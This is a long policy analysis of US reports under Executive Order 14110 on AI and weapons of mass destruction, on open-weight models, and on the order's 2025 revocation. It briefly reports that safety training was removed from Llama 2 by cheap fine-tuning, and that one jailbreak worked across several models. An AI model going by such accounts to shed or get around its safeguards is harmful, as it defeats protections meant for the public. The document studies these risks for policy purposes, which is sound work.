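Two former officials gave ABC's Barr (2024) differing views. Javed Ali, a former senior counterterrorism coordinator at the National Security Council, thought AI would probably help more with research and theoretical design than with manufacture and deployment, especially for nuclear weapons. John Cohen, a former acting head of intelligence at Homeland Security, was more worried. He said terrorists could use AI to get instructions, pick targets and find the most disruptive way to deliver a weapon. Their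 views are largely compatible, because Cohen was also talking about explosives, which take far fewer difficult steps to make than a working biological weapon.

CWMD also pointed to cloud labs, which could make laboratory work less of an obstacle. A cloud lab is an automated laboratory where customers design experiments on a computer and machines in another building carry them out, so customers need neither their own equipment nor much practical skill. Nextgov reported CWMD's concern that attackers could use these labs to develop parts of a weapon remotely, perhaps anonymously. The company that runs a cloud lab can check its customers and refuse orders, which nobody can do with a private laboratory in a garage. Whether cloud labs make attacks easier overall therefore depends mostly on how carefully the companies check.

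Callahan called the boundary between designing something on a screen and making it in real life the "digital to physical frontier". She told FedScoop that breaching it was probably the risk for the next three to five years, and that she hoped doing so would still be hard.

### Uneven testing and scattered laws

Developers were already testing and red-teaming their models internally. But their methods varied and they had limited access to weapons expertise, according to a summary by Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Callahan told the podcast that some companies had hired chemists and biologists, some relied on their ordinary safety teams, and some had asked the government to examine their models.

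This finding is probably the best supported in the report, because CWMD had spoken to all the main developers and was well placed to compare them. Its cause is also clear. A language-model company can hire a good biologist, but much of what it needs to know to recognize a dangerous answer, such as which materials worry the government most, may be known only to people with security clearances. Without that knowledge, a company can miss a dangerous answer or, just as easily, block a harmless one that students and doctors need.

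Callahan compared this with online advertising in the early 2000s, when she advised companies on privacy. Advertisers had agreed to regulate themselves, but the standards were loose and poorly enforced, so each company claimed to comply in its own way and the industry ended up in a "race to the bottom". She feared the same would happen with the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House in 2023. The companies promised to look at high-risk areas such as chemical and biological threats, but did not specify how they would do it.

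CWMD wrote that "known limitations" in US chemical and biological security rules and their enforcement, combined with more use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, whether "intentional" or "unintentional". The reasoning is that a weak rule does limited harm while few people can exploit it, and AI could increase their number. Callahan mentioned one such limitation to Nover, the lapse of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a programme for securing sites that hold dangerous chemicals. The report went beyond its instruction, which was about deliberate misuse, by including unintentional outcomes. Callahan said explicitly that well-meaning scientists could do harm by accident with the same tools.

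According to FedScoop, no "overarching legal or regulatory framework" covered AI research and development, and responsibility was spread across agencies that did not always share information easily. CWMD thought existing law, including export controls, intellectual property and the screening of foreign investment, could fill some of the gap. Callahan saw the spread of responsibility as a weakness because no one was in charge, but also as a strength because the government could attack a problem from several directions. For example, she suggested it might pursue someone who misused copyrighted research to develop a threat. Copyright law seems unlikely to deter a terrorist, but it might make a company more careful about its training data. Export controls fit better because they already cover some dangerous goods and technical information.

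### Uses in defence

The order had also called for an assessment of how AI could help counter these threats. AI's ability to find patterns in large amounts of data can help people detect outbreaks as well as design molecules. Nextgov reported that the uses CWMD named included disease surveillance, diagnostics and threat detection. Axios also listed tools to trace an attack to its source, monitor whether countries comply with weapons treaties, and detect signs of an attack before it happens. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats* also mentioned support for the National Biodefense Strategy and for cooperation with other countries.

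Callahan testified in March that CWMD was already applying AI to cargo screening, biosurveillance (watching for unusual outbreaks) and detection equipment. The defensive half of the report therefore had working examples, which the other half lacked, though Callahan gave no figures for how well they performed. Better detection helps at a late stage, once someone has made or released a weapon, while CWMD's recommendations were mostly about the earlier stages.

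### The recommendations

CWMD's recommendations were not binding, as Nextgov noted. Callahan told Nover that the office was not asking for new powers or regulations "in the first instance" and would revisit the question if it found gaps. Many of the proposals could start as guidance, but some would need funding to work, and a few would need an Act of Congress to bind anyone unwilling to cooperate.

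| Recommendation | What it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test questions, with thresholds for unacceptable answers | Guidance and money | Specialists must write the questions, protect them and keep them current |
| Outside testing before a model's release | Guidance if voluntary, a law if compulsory | No statute set up a general testing regime |
| Reports of hazards after release | Guidance if voluntary, probably a law if compulsory | Developers mostly choose what they disclose |
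| Graded release of code and weights | Guidance | Developers already decide what to publish |
| Safe harbour for people who report a danger | Probably a law | One agency's promise may not stop a prosecutor or a private lawsuit |
| Keeping sensitive data out of public databases | Guidance for federal data, agreements or a law for the rest | The government controls only its own databases |
| Customer checks for high-risk tools and data | Guidance, or a law to reach unwilling sellers | Careful sellers can start at once, but buyers can go elsewhere |
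| Training for testers with background checks or clearances | Money | The government already has the experts and the clearance system |
| Closer oversight of cloud labs | Guidance, then a law for binding rules | Operators are largely private |

The safe harbour is the only proposal that Callahan herself said might require regulation. The other entries are inferences from what each proposal would involve.

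CWMD wanted the government to create evaluation standards for language models, with "questions or lines of questioning" and thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". FedScoop found it unclear what this would mean in practice. Testers would probably put the same questions to every model and grade the answers against a fixed threshold. If an answer crossed it, the developer would retrain the model or add a filter. Two companies with the same result could then no longer draw opposite conclusions from it.

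Setting the line is much harder than drawing up the list. An answer that is useless to a novice may be valuable to a trained chemist, and some worrying answers are in any library. The questions are also sensitive, because a list of everything the government fears would help an attacker. Callahan wanted the US AI Safety Institute to turn the government's expertise into unclassified material that developers could use, without giving them a "recipe". The institute had just hired staff for chemical and biological risks.

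She wanted the government to supply benchmarks and companies to test their own products, rather than have the government red-team private models itself. So that companies would not be the only judges of their own models, CWMD also proposed a standard framework under which third parties would evaluate and red-team models before release. The framework would also have developers report potential hazards after release, since users will try things that testers did not think of. According to FedScoop, CWMD also wanted the government to train testers on high-risk materials if they passed background checks or obtained clearances. This would address the lack of expertise, but slowly if many people needed clearances.

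The report recommends "granular release practices" for code and model weights, which Nextgov connected mainly with biological design tools (software that proposes new proteins or other biological molecules) and with foundation models built for chemistry or biology. Under such practices, a developer might share a tool with vetted researchers first and release the weights later, or never. MeriTalk reported a related recommendation to protect weights from theft and leaks, partly through training on cybersecurity and insider threats.

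Callahan told Nover that she cared more about what data had gone into a model than about whether it was open. That position is reasonable for a model that never learned anything dangerous, but weaker for one that did, because a developer can add a filter to a model it hosts but not to copies that people have already downloaded. The order had left open-weight models to the Commerce Department.

CWMD proposed criteria for the "tactical exclusion and/or protection" of sensitive chemical and biological data from public databases on which developers might train. The word "tactical" suggests a short list of the most dangerous material, which would hinder ordinary researchers less than broad secrecy would. Section 4.7 of the order, in the text on GovInfo, already covered part of this. It required a council of federal data officers to write guidelines for security reviews of government data that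 could aid CBRN weapons, and required agencies to review their datasets within 180 days of those guidelines.

Callahan admitted that it would be "very hard" to protect what was already on the internet, and existing models had learned from it. Exclusion would therefore work best for new data and for the specialist databases that publishers keep behind subscriptions. For these she suggested "know your customer" checks, a term from banking, where banks must establish who a client is before opening an account. CWMD proposed the same idea for high-risk tools and services, which MeriTalk reported included biological design tools and chemical software for planning how to make a molecule. The order's synthesis screening rests on the same principle, that sellers who question their customers provide a barrier even if no one controls the AI model.

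Callahan described to Nover a habit of speaking up, so that a laboratory worker or supplier who noticed something odd would report it. Callahan also described a safe harbour that would protect people who came forward from civil or criminal action, including those who had created a new threat by accident. Without that protection, a scientist in that position would have good reason to delete the file and say nothing. If the protection were too broad, a careless or malicious person could report a project late to escape punishment, so a law would need conditions, such as acting promptly and in good faith.

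CWMD also asked laboratories to consider naming an official to guard the step from digital design to physical work. Other proposals dealt with the government's own practices, and the White House could have adopted them itself. They included common rules on what to classify, more sharing of threat information with states and cities, and AI-specific additions to three national security memorandums.

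### How far it met the instruction

The order had told the department to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" the relevant models, "including requirements for safety evaluations and guardrails". CWMD's proposals covered oversight fairly well, touching every stage the order named, from the data used in training to the release and use of a finished model. But they largely left out regulation. Instead of the requirements the order asked for, CWMD offered standards, frameworks and practices that companies could adopt.

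This was deliberate. Callahan told FedScoop that both the President and Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, thought regulating AI might not help because regulation tended to address "yesterday's problem". She wanted to write detailed guidance with the companies, use existing law where it applied, and go to Congress only once gaps had become clear. In mid-2024 there was a decent case for this approach. By her account AI had not yet made these weapons easier to create, the companies were cooperative, and a law that specified test questions would have gone out of date quickly.

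Callahan's own comparison with online advertising points to a weakness in CWMD's plan. She said the advertising scheme had failed because it lacked precise standards and enforcement. CWMD's plan would have supplied the standards but relied on existing law for enforcement. Callahan suggested to Nover that companies that broke their voluntary commitments could even face civil penalties, but she did not say under which law. A foreign company, or one that never made a commitment, would have had little to fear. CWMD had also already found gaps in the law, so it is not obvious what further evidence it was waiting for. The report could have named a trigger, such as a model crossing the danger threshold in testing, at which the President should ask Congress for compulsory rules, but no outlet reported that it did. Two years later, the Trump administration kept to voluntary oversight of advanced models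 in Executive Order 14409, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The report only partly answered the question of which types of model pose a risk. According to press coverage, CWMD distinguished large language models from biological design tools, foundation models trained for chemistry or biology, and chemical planning software. This was useful because a policy aimed only at the biggest chatbots would miss the specialised tools. But no outlet reported a ranking of the types, or a level of size or skill at which a model becomes dangerous. CWMD left the thresholds to future standards. Some of the missing detail may have been due to caution, since others might read the report, and Callahan told Nover that she did not want to "give away too many secrets".

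The order had required that assessment of model types and the recommendations as part of a report on "the progress of these efforts", which left some room for unfinished work. The department treated the report as a start. Mayorkas wrote in it that it aimed to set longer-term objectives and guide later work between agencies, and a spokesperson told Nextgov that CWMD would look for ways to carry out the recommendations through existing federal groups and White House efforts. On 1 July, a little over six months before the change of administration, Callahan said her office was working on an implementation plan.

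## The Commerce Department report on open-weight models

NTIA had to assess, for the Commerce Department, what changes when a developer lets anyone download a model. It published its report on 30 July 2024 and advised the government not to restrict the models then available but to monitor later ones for danger.

### Why public weights are a separate question

Many developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and give users access through a website or an API (an interface that lets other software send the model requests). These developers can monitor what users ask, filter the answers and close accounts. A developer who publishes the weights loses most of that control, according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

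Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. A site such as Hugging Face, where developers post models, can delete its copy, but people who have downloaded the weights can pass them on. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

Users can also fine-tune the model, which takes far less money, skill and computing power than training a new one. Fine-tuning can teach a model a neglected language or undo its safety training. NTIA cited researchers who had removed the safety features from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 without degrading its performance.

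The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see what people do with it, because they run it on their own or rented computers. OpenAI told NTIA that it and Microsoft had recently disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its models, and that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the weights on their own hardware. NTIA also noted that these were closed models, so keeping the weights private had not prevented the hackers from using them.

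Users can also "jailbreak" a closed model by finding a prompt that gets past its safeguards, so the difference between open and closed models is one of degree. One method that worked on Llama 2 also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. But the developer of a closed model can respond to a jailbreak, whereas users of a model with public weights can keep using the old copy.

The same features account for most of the benefits. A hospital can run a model on patient records without sending them to another company. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, and outsiders can check a developer's safety claims. According to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, a team that included industry researchers said it could not have studied how models memorise their training data without EleutherAI's public models and dataset. A start-up can build a product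 without paying for each use or depending on a rival that could cut off its access.

### The consultation

NTIA published its request for comment in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February 2024, with replies due by 27 March. It had nine numbered questions and nearly forty sub-questions. Some were about definitions, such as whether weights become "widely available" once 10,000 or a million organisations have them. NTIA also sought evidence on how the risks of open models compare with those of closed models and other software, how long open models take to match closed ones, and whether anyone can regain control of weights after release. It asked who should act, and whether hosting sites should refuse models that fail a safety standard. It also asked whether the order's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations would remain a useful measure of risk.

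NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events. It did not sort the comments by position, but those it quoted fall roughly into two groups.

Companies that publish weights, and groups that campaign for open software, mostly opposed restrictions. Databricks, a data company that releases its own models, wanted open weights allowed "even at the frontier level". GitHub, which hosts software, wrote that the available evidence did not support government restrictions. The Center for Democracy & Technology, Mozilla and the Abundance Institute also argued that the Constitution might protect publishing weights as speech, since some US courts have treated source code that way.

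The other camp wanted developers to keep more control or the government to be ready to step in. Anthony Barrett, an individual commenter, proposed releasing models in stages and publishing the weights only after a trial period without serious harm. The Transformative Futures Institute recommended access through APIs. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security considered the biological risks grave enough for the government to prepare export controls on models, but did not want them imposed immediately. Thorn, a child-protection group, reported that people were already using open models to make sexual images of children.

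Meta's strategy involved publishing weights, while OpenAI sold access to models without releasing their weights. Commenters still agreed fairly widely on a method. Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce and Johns Hopkins all told NTIA that it should judge open models by their marginal risk. But commenters expected different results. GitHub thought the method had already shown that restrictions were unjustified, while Johns Hopkins thought nobody had yet done the most important measurements.

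### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of open weights is the risk they add to what people could already do. NTIA applied the idea to benefits as well, and counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it passed three comparisons:

- **With closed models.** Open weights must make a difference to its size. If a closed model would help a criminal just as much, the harm does not count.
- **With other technology.** The harm must be greater than people could do with search engines, other non-AI tools, or AI models outside the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. NTIA took that definition to exclude models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
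- **With models already released.** The harm must come from future models, over and above the open-weight models that people already have. NTIA considered this comparison most relevant to restrictions on weights, because a ban cannot recall a model that is already public.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much total and marginal risk can differ. Suppose officials are worried about frauds against hospitals and can estimate how many to expect each year.

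| What fraudsters can use | Expected frauds a year |
|---|---|
| Search engines, ordinary software and small AI models | 100 |
| All of that, plus large closed models | 130 |
| All of that, plus the large open-weight models already released | 150 |
| All of that, plus one new open-weight model | 160 |

The total risk after the new release is 160 frauds a year. Large AI models of every kind account for 60, including 30 from large open-weight models. The new model adds 10, the most that a ban on releasing it could prevent. An official who weighed the drawbacks of a ban against all 160 frauds would greatly overestimate its benefit.

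NTIA's method amounts to a subtraction, though NTIA did not write it as a formula. If B is everything people can already use, m is the new model and R is the expected harm, the marginal risk is R(B + m) − R(B). Marginal benefits can be calculated the same way. If the new model also helped hospital security staff stop 15 frauds a year, releasing it would reduce the total number of frauds.

This is the right calculation for a single decision about a single model because it measures what the decision can change. But the result depends on B, which can change for reasons unrelated to the model.

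Suppose closed developers' safeguards weakened, so that closed models alone would lead to 150 frauds instead of 130, while the total with every model available stayed at 160. Large open-weight models would then add 10 frauds instead of 30, and would look safer only because closed models had become more dangerous.

Each release also raises the baseline for the next. If officials step in only when a new model would add 20 frauds a year, and five developers then each release a model that adds 10, the officials never act, although the yearly number rises from 150 to 200. NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another, but its third comparison leaves out the harm that existing open models already make possible. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing harm with its level on a fixed date, which would show the total of many small increases.

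The second comparison is also a problem, because the clearest harm in the report comes from image generators far too small to meet the order's definition. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the best known, has 860 million parameters. If small models already cause this harm, large open models add little to it, and under a strict reading NTIA should have set most of it aside. NTIA sensibly reported the harm anyway, as a guide to what larger models might do, but it did not keep strictly to its own test.

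The method also needs evidence that is hard to get, because the third comparison concerns models that are not yet public and researchers mostly study those that are. NTIA acknowledged that proof of a risk serious enough to justify restrictions might therefore come only after the model that caused it had been released.

### Findings by area

#### Public safety

NTIA stated flatly that no current model, open or closed, gave non-experts more help with CBRN weapons than the internet did. An endnote gives Google's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a possible counterexample. Homeland Security's weapons office had reached a similar view of the models of the time. The evidence was thinner than NTIA's wording suggests. NTIA admitted that earlier tests might not have covered all the relevant models, and Johns Hopkins had told it that no study had examined large models deliberately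 trained on material such as virology papers.

Johns Hopkins also gave NTIA an example of how quickly users can extend a model. Less than a month after the release of Evo, an open model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a type of virus that infects humans. Evo has about 7 billion parameters, too few to meet the order's definition, but NTIA said biological design tools of any size belonged in the discussion if they were capable enough.

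NTIA thought open models would probably affect cybersecurity most in the short term through phishing and other ways of tricking people. It doubted that they would transform hacking, since free attack tools were already common and skilled hackers might not bother to change their methods. One of Meta's open models may already have helped criminals steal employees' login details. Open models also help defenders, because a firm can fine-tune one to detect attacks without sending its network data to anyone else.

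The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model also mentions models that evade human control. NTIA addressed this risk in an endnote, calling it speculative and saying existing AI agents were too limited to cause such harm. It added that open weights would matter if that changed, because users can remove safeguards and give a model more permissions than its developer intended.

#### Geopolitics

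The main worry was that rival governments could use American models for military and intelligence work. US export controls limit some countries' access to advanced chips, which slows the training of powerful models, but running a downloaded model takes far fewer chips than training one. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had used the design and training process of Meta's Llama models to build their own models of similar quality.

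NTIA also thought open weights could strengthen American influence. If American models were free and good, it expected other countries to build on them rather than on a competitor's, which would give the United States more say over technical standards. It listed South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland among the economies that actively supported open models. It did not know how much open weights contributed to foreign military research, partly because foreign governments could also use closed models or develop their own.

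#### Society

NTIA came closest to a firm finding of added harm on sexual images. People were using open image models to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent. Before these tools, a realistic fake took skill and time. With an open model, a user needs only some pictures for fine-tuning to make as many fakes as they like, while the provider of a closed model can block such requests. NTIA concluded that open models had raised the risk above that of both closed models and older technology. However, someone had used a closed model to make the fake images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024.

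The evidence on political fakes and disinformation was mixed. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls imitating President Biden's voice, made with a company's closed voice-cloning tool. Some researchers argued, in comments to NTIA or in earlier work, that the hard part of a disinformation campaign is getting people to see the material, and that making it easier to produce does little to help with that. On discrimination, users can remove an open model's protections against bias, but outside researchers can also test it for bias more thoroughly.

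#### Competition and research

Training a leading model is very expensive and copying it is cheap, so the market tends towards a few large firms. To illustrate the gap in computing power, NTIA compared the more than $7 billion Meta expected to spend on AI chips in 2024 alone with the $2.6 billion over six years the government had asked for to fund a shared national research resource. Open weights let universities and small companies start from a finished model.

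NTIA expected open weights to help competition mostly among products built on top of models. It thought they were unlikely to change who could train the most advanced models, which still takes computing power, data and staff. Open weights could even make the market look more competitive than it is, and a large company might publish a model so that others come to depend on its technology.

#### Uncertainty

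NTIA discussed uncertainty separately, noting that tests can show what a model can do but cannot predict every use people will find for it. The more people have a model, the more uses they will find, good and bad. NTIA therefore declined to say whether the added risks of open weights outweighed the added benefits, overall or in any of these areas.

### The conclusion on restrictions

NTIA considered three policies: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or even subsidising openness. It chose monitoring, along with some support for open models. The evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were justified at the time or that they never would be.

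NTIA's objections to restrictions were mostly practical. It argued that restrictions would slow research on safety and bias, push investment and talent abroad, and do little about models published in other countries. They might also miss harmful models. A rule limited to models above 10 billion parameters, for example, would not have covered the small image generators that were causing the most visible harm. NTIA admitted that narrow restrictions on certain types of model would have fewer drawbacks than broad ones.

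The press release from NTIA (2024) was more enthusiastic than the agency's analysis, describing the recommendations as "embracing openness". The companion fact sheet from NTIA (2024) was closer to the finding because it limited the advice against restrictions to "currently available systems".

### The monitoring scheme

The first step was to collect evidence. NTIA wanted the government to standardise tests and audits and, where the law allowed, require some developers of closed models to undergo them. Testing the best closed models gives early warning because open models will probably gain the same dangerous abilities within months or years. The government would also do and fund research, and set rules for which models need testing before their weights become public.

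Officials would use this evidence to list risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, they would choose one or more indicators, a threshold for each, and possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as how well an AI agent can act outside a chat window, or social, such as how easily people can buy certain materials.

In the second step, officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds. They would also measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway", because a restriction works best before an ability reaches an open model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lag is 12 months. If testers need three months to confirm a danger, agencies four months to agree on a response and lawyers six months to put it into effect, the rule would take effect a month after the ability reached open models.

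Commenters gave NTIA very different estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. The Center for AI Policy put the lag at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which makes image generators, thought it was shrinking, since by its count open models took about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta said that nobody could give a general estimate. A week before NTIA's report, Meta released Llama 3.1. Its largest version rivalled the best closed models and beat them on some tests, according to McKay's *NTIA Recommends Monitoring, But Not Restricting Open-Weight AI Models*. If an open model ever takes the lead, closed models can no longer give advance warning of its risks.

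Officials would also have to keep revising which models they monitor, because size does not reliably predict ability. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on several tests, although only the older model was large enough to meet the order's definition. NTIA suggested looking at ten factors, including training data, computing power, the number of people who use a model and its results on particular tasks.

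The third step was to act if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. The government could stop a developer from publishing weights or, in an extreme case, from offering the model at all. It could also limit harm without restricting the model, for example by controlling dangerous materials, improving email filters or helping victims.

NTIA illustrated the scheme with a sample grid for the risk that AI lets more people in the United States build a weapon. The columns show the least qualified person who could build it with a model's help, and the rows show where that person could get the materials. In the cells, "models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models of certain types, "materials" means restricting particular materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with sensitive data.

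| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light rules | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Do nothing |
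| Specialist supplier, heavy rules | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

If someone with a specialised master's degree could use a chatbot to make the weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without restrictions, the agency in charge would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the supplier were already heavily regulated, the agency would do nothing.

NTIA offered the grid as an example of the reasoning and left the real grids to specialists. The grid still differs from the method in the rest of the report, because its columns show what a person can do with a model but not what the same person could have done without it. NTIA told evaluators to consider how much extra help the model gives, but the grid has no place to record the answer. The grid improves on the report's usual method in one way. Because it measures ability against a fixed scale,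 it would reveal a series of small steps that each looked harmless compared with the one before.

### What the scheme left open

The grid is the closest NTIA came to setting a threshold. NTIA gave no test score, number of incidents or length of lag at which the government should act. It also gave no common measure for weighing, for example, a small rise in the chance of a biological attack against cheaper software for thousands of companies. It set no budget or timetable and named no agency to run the whole scheme, although it admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

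The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models* described the monitoring system as making use of the US AI Safety Institute. That was a natural guess, since NTIA had mentioned the institute's plans to test leading models before and after release. But the institute worked with companies that had models to test, and the monitoring also needed people to track crime, markets and the sale of materials.

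The legal basis for restricting weights was also unclear. NTIA mentioned export-control law and new legislation as possible routes, but did not examine in detail what powers the government had. Without a law already in place, passing one could take up much of the time available to act.

### For and against the conclusion

Supporters liked the weight NTIA gave to benefits. In the Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), its policy director Prem Trivedi praised the agency for recognizing that open models could help public safety, American interests abroad, competition and research. The case for waiting is strongest for the models available at the time. By NTIA's account, these models gave would-be weapon makers no more help than the internet did, many people were already using them productively, and a ban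 could not have removed them.

The main objection to waiting for sufficient evidence before restricting open-weight models is that the government cannot take back a model once it is released. It can lift a mistaken restriction later, and the loss is mostly delay. Waiting therefore puts the burden of proof on those who favor restriction, even though their mistakes are easier to correct. Barrett's proposal for staged release would put the burden on the developer instead.

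NTIA's main answer was that banning the release of some or all weights would cut off evidence the government needed. This argument is good against a broad ban but weaker against a narrow one. Much of the early warning in NTIA's own scheme comes from closed models, which a ban on publishing weights would leave in place, and researchers could still study the open models already in circulation. NTIA had a better answer in the lag between closed and open models. If officials test closed models and have a response ready, they may be able to restrict a dangerous type of model before an open version exists. NTIA's case for waiting therefore depends on the government building the monitoring system quickly.

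People who wanted no restrictions also had reason to object. Audits and disclosure cost money, and NTIA accepted that the burden could be heaviest for small companies. It thought doing nothing would be worse, because officials would have little idea what to expect.

The free-speech argument would matter most if the government tried to use the powers that NTIA wanted to keep in reserve. NTIA also cited Alan Rozenshtein's reply on the legal site Lawfare, which denies that there is any general constitutional right to distribute weights. NTIA expected fewer legal challenges to a restriction based on what a model can do, such as evade human control, than to one based on what it expresses. It left the courts to decide how to distinguish the two.

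## The revocation of January 2025 and what replaced the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than six months after NTIA published the report the order had called for. His Executive Order 14148 revoked it along with many of Biden's other measures, listing it as item (ggg) of section 2 (Federal Register, 2025). Trump later put the total at 78 orders and memoranda (Federal Register, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

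Executive Order 14148 gives no AI-specific reason for revoking the 2023 order. In its opening section, Trump criticised diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy. But Republicans had already called the 2023 order "dangerous" in their party platform and argued that it would hinder AI development, according to FedScoop. A law-firm alert of 22 January, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), treated the revocation as expected. It was not yet clear how the new administration would handle projects agencies had begun under the 2023 order.

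### The review order

The next day, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Section 5(a) required the President's science and technology adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to review "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" that agencies had taken under the 2023 order, working with whichever agency heads they thought relevant.

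They had to identify any action that was, or might be, inconsistent with US policy on AI or an obstacle to it. Trump defined that policy as preserving and increasing American "global AI dominance" to promote the economy, national security and human flourishing. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind the actions identified, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. If that took time, they had to grant all available exemptions in the meantime.

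The test is loose enough to justify most decisions. A reviewer could reject a safety measure as an obstacle to dominance or defend it on grounds of national security. Of the three main reports, NTIA's fitted the new policy best, since the agency had advised against restricting open-weight models. Homeland Security's CBRN report fitted worst, because it recommended closer oversight of how developers test and release models. But none of them imposed a duty on any company, so it is hard to see how any could have been an obstacle.

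The White House does not appear to have published the result of the review, and the order did not require it to. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers considered the reports at all. The only deadline for the review was the word "immediately". (The American Immigration Lawyers Association gave 180 days in its summary, AILA's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but that was the time limit for a separate task, the AI Action Plan.)

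A second, broader review ran alongside this one. In Executive Order 14148, Trump told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything the government had done under all the revoked measures, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. He also told the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memorandums and recommend which to cancel. That review probably included the three memorandums to which Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD) had wanted to add provisions on AI.

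### What revocation does to a report

After the revocation on 20 January 2025, officials no longer had to do anything solely because Biden's 2023 order required it. Any remaining deadlines and recurring duties under the order lapsed.

Trump's revocation of the order did not withdraw the finished reports, which did not depend on the order once they existed and had no legal force to cancel. Treasury, Homeland Security or Commerce could still have withdrawn its own report by taking it off the web or disowning its conclusions. The phrase "other actions" in the review clause was broad enough to cover that, but each withdrawal would have needed a separate decision.

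The effect on each piece of work therefore depended on how far it had got.

| Work under the 2023 order | Position on 20 January 2025 | Effect of the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury, CBRN and open-weight reports | Finished and public | None on the documents |
| Yearly sector assessments | Second round due on 28 January | The duty ended eight days before the deadline |
| Steps to make the infrastructure guidelines mandatory | Due by 22 December 2024 | The duty ended |
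| Guidance on labelling synthetic content | Deadlines running to mid-2025 | The remaining deadlines lapsed |
| National Academies' biosecurity study | Under contract, not yet published | None directly, because the duty to finish came from the contract |
| Developers' reports on their largest models | Required by the order | The requirement ended |

Agencies could still choose to continue any of this work. Executive Order 14148 expressly preserved the authority that Congress has given to departments, and Treasury needs no presidential order to study bank fraud. But the deadlines and the White House AI Council no longer put pressure on agencies to deliver.

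Rules and binding guidance are harder to cancel. A final rule that an agency made under a power granted by Congress stays in force when the President revokes the order that prompted it. To repeal it, the agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons. This is why Trump told agency heads to act "consistent with applicable law" and to offer exemptions until their changes were final. Guidance that binds only the government is easier to change than a rule. The review order gave the White House budget director 60 days to revise two memoranda to agencies, on using AI and on buying it.

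Policies that an agency has adopted without a formal rule fall in between. After the 2023 order, officials had changed immigration policy, including policy on the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, to attract people with AI skills. AILA could not tell whether the review order would undo those changes. Until the agency acted, applicants and their lawyers did not know which policy would apply.

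The 2023 order had also amended Executive Order 13694, in which President Barack Obama declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity in 2015. That order let the government use emergency economic powers against those responsible. In a letter to Congress on 17 March 2025, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump reported that he had revoked the 2023 order but that the 2015 emergency remained in effect, which meant he could still use those powers.

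### Four ways a finding can survive

The revocation did not settle what happened to the findings, and people might mean four different things when they say a finding survived.

In the simplest sense, a report survived the revocation if people can still read it. This is useful, because a bank's risk officer can use Treasury's advice whoever is president. But a report can stay online for years without anyone in government opening it. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported that Trump removed Biden's AI policy documents from the White House website in his first week. That is weak evidence of what happened to the reports, because every new administration replaces that website and the three departments had published their reports themselves.

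A finding can also survive if staff at the office responsible for it stay and continue the work. They may know things that never went into the report, such as which company's tests were weak. But an office can outlast its findings. NTIA still existed in December 2025, when Trump gave its head a role in discouraging states from regulating AI. That role was unrelated to the monitoring scheme NTIA had proposed for open-weight models.

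Later policy may repeat a recommendation. This is the most tempting evidence because matching lines are easy to find by comparing two documents. Finally, events may confirm a finding, whether or not any official remembers it. This is easier to show for a precise claim than for a vague one, since almost any later crime involving AI will seem to confirm a warning that AI "could" help criminals. A finding can also go out of date without ever having been wrong. For example, NTIA's statement that models gave would-be weapon makers no more help than the internet was about models available in mid-2024.

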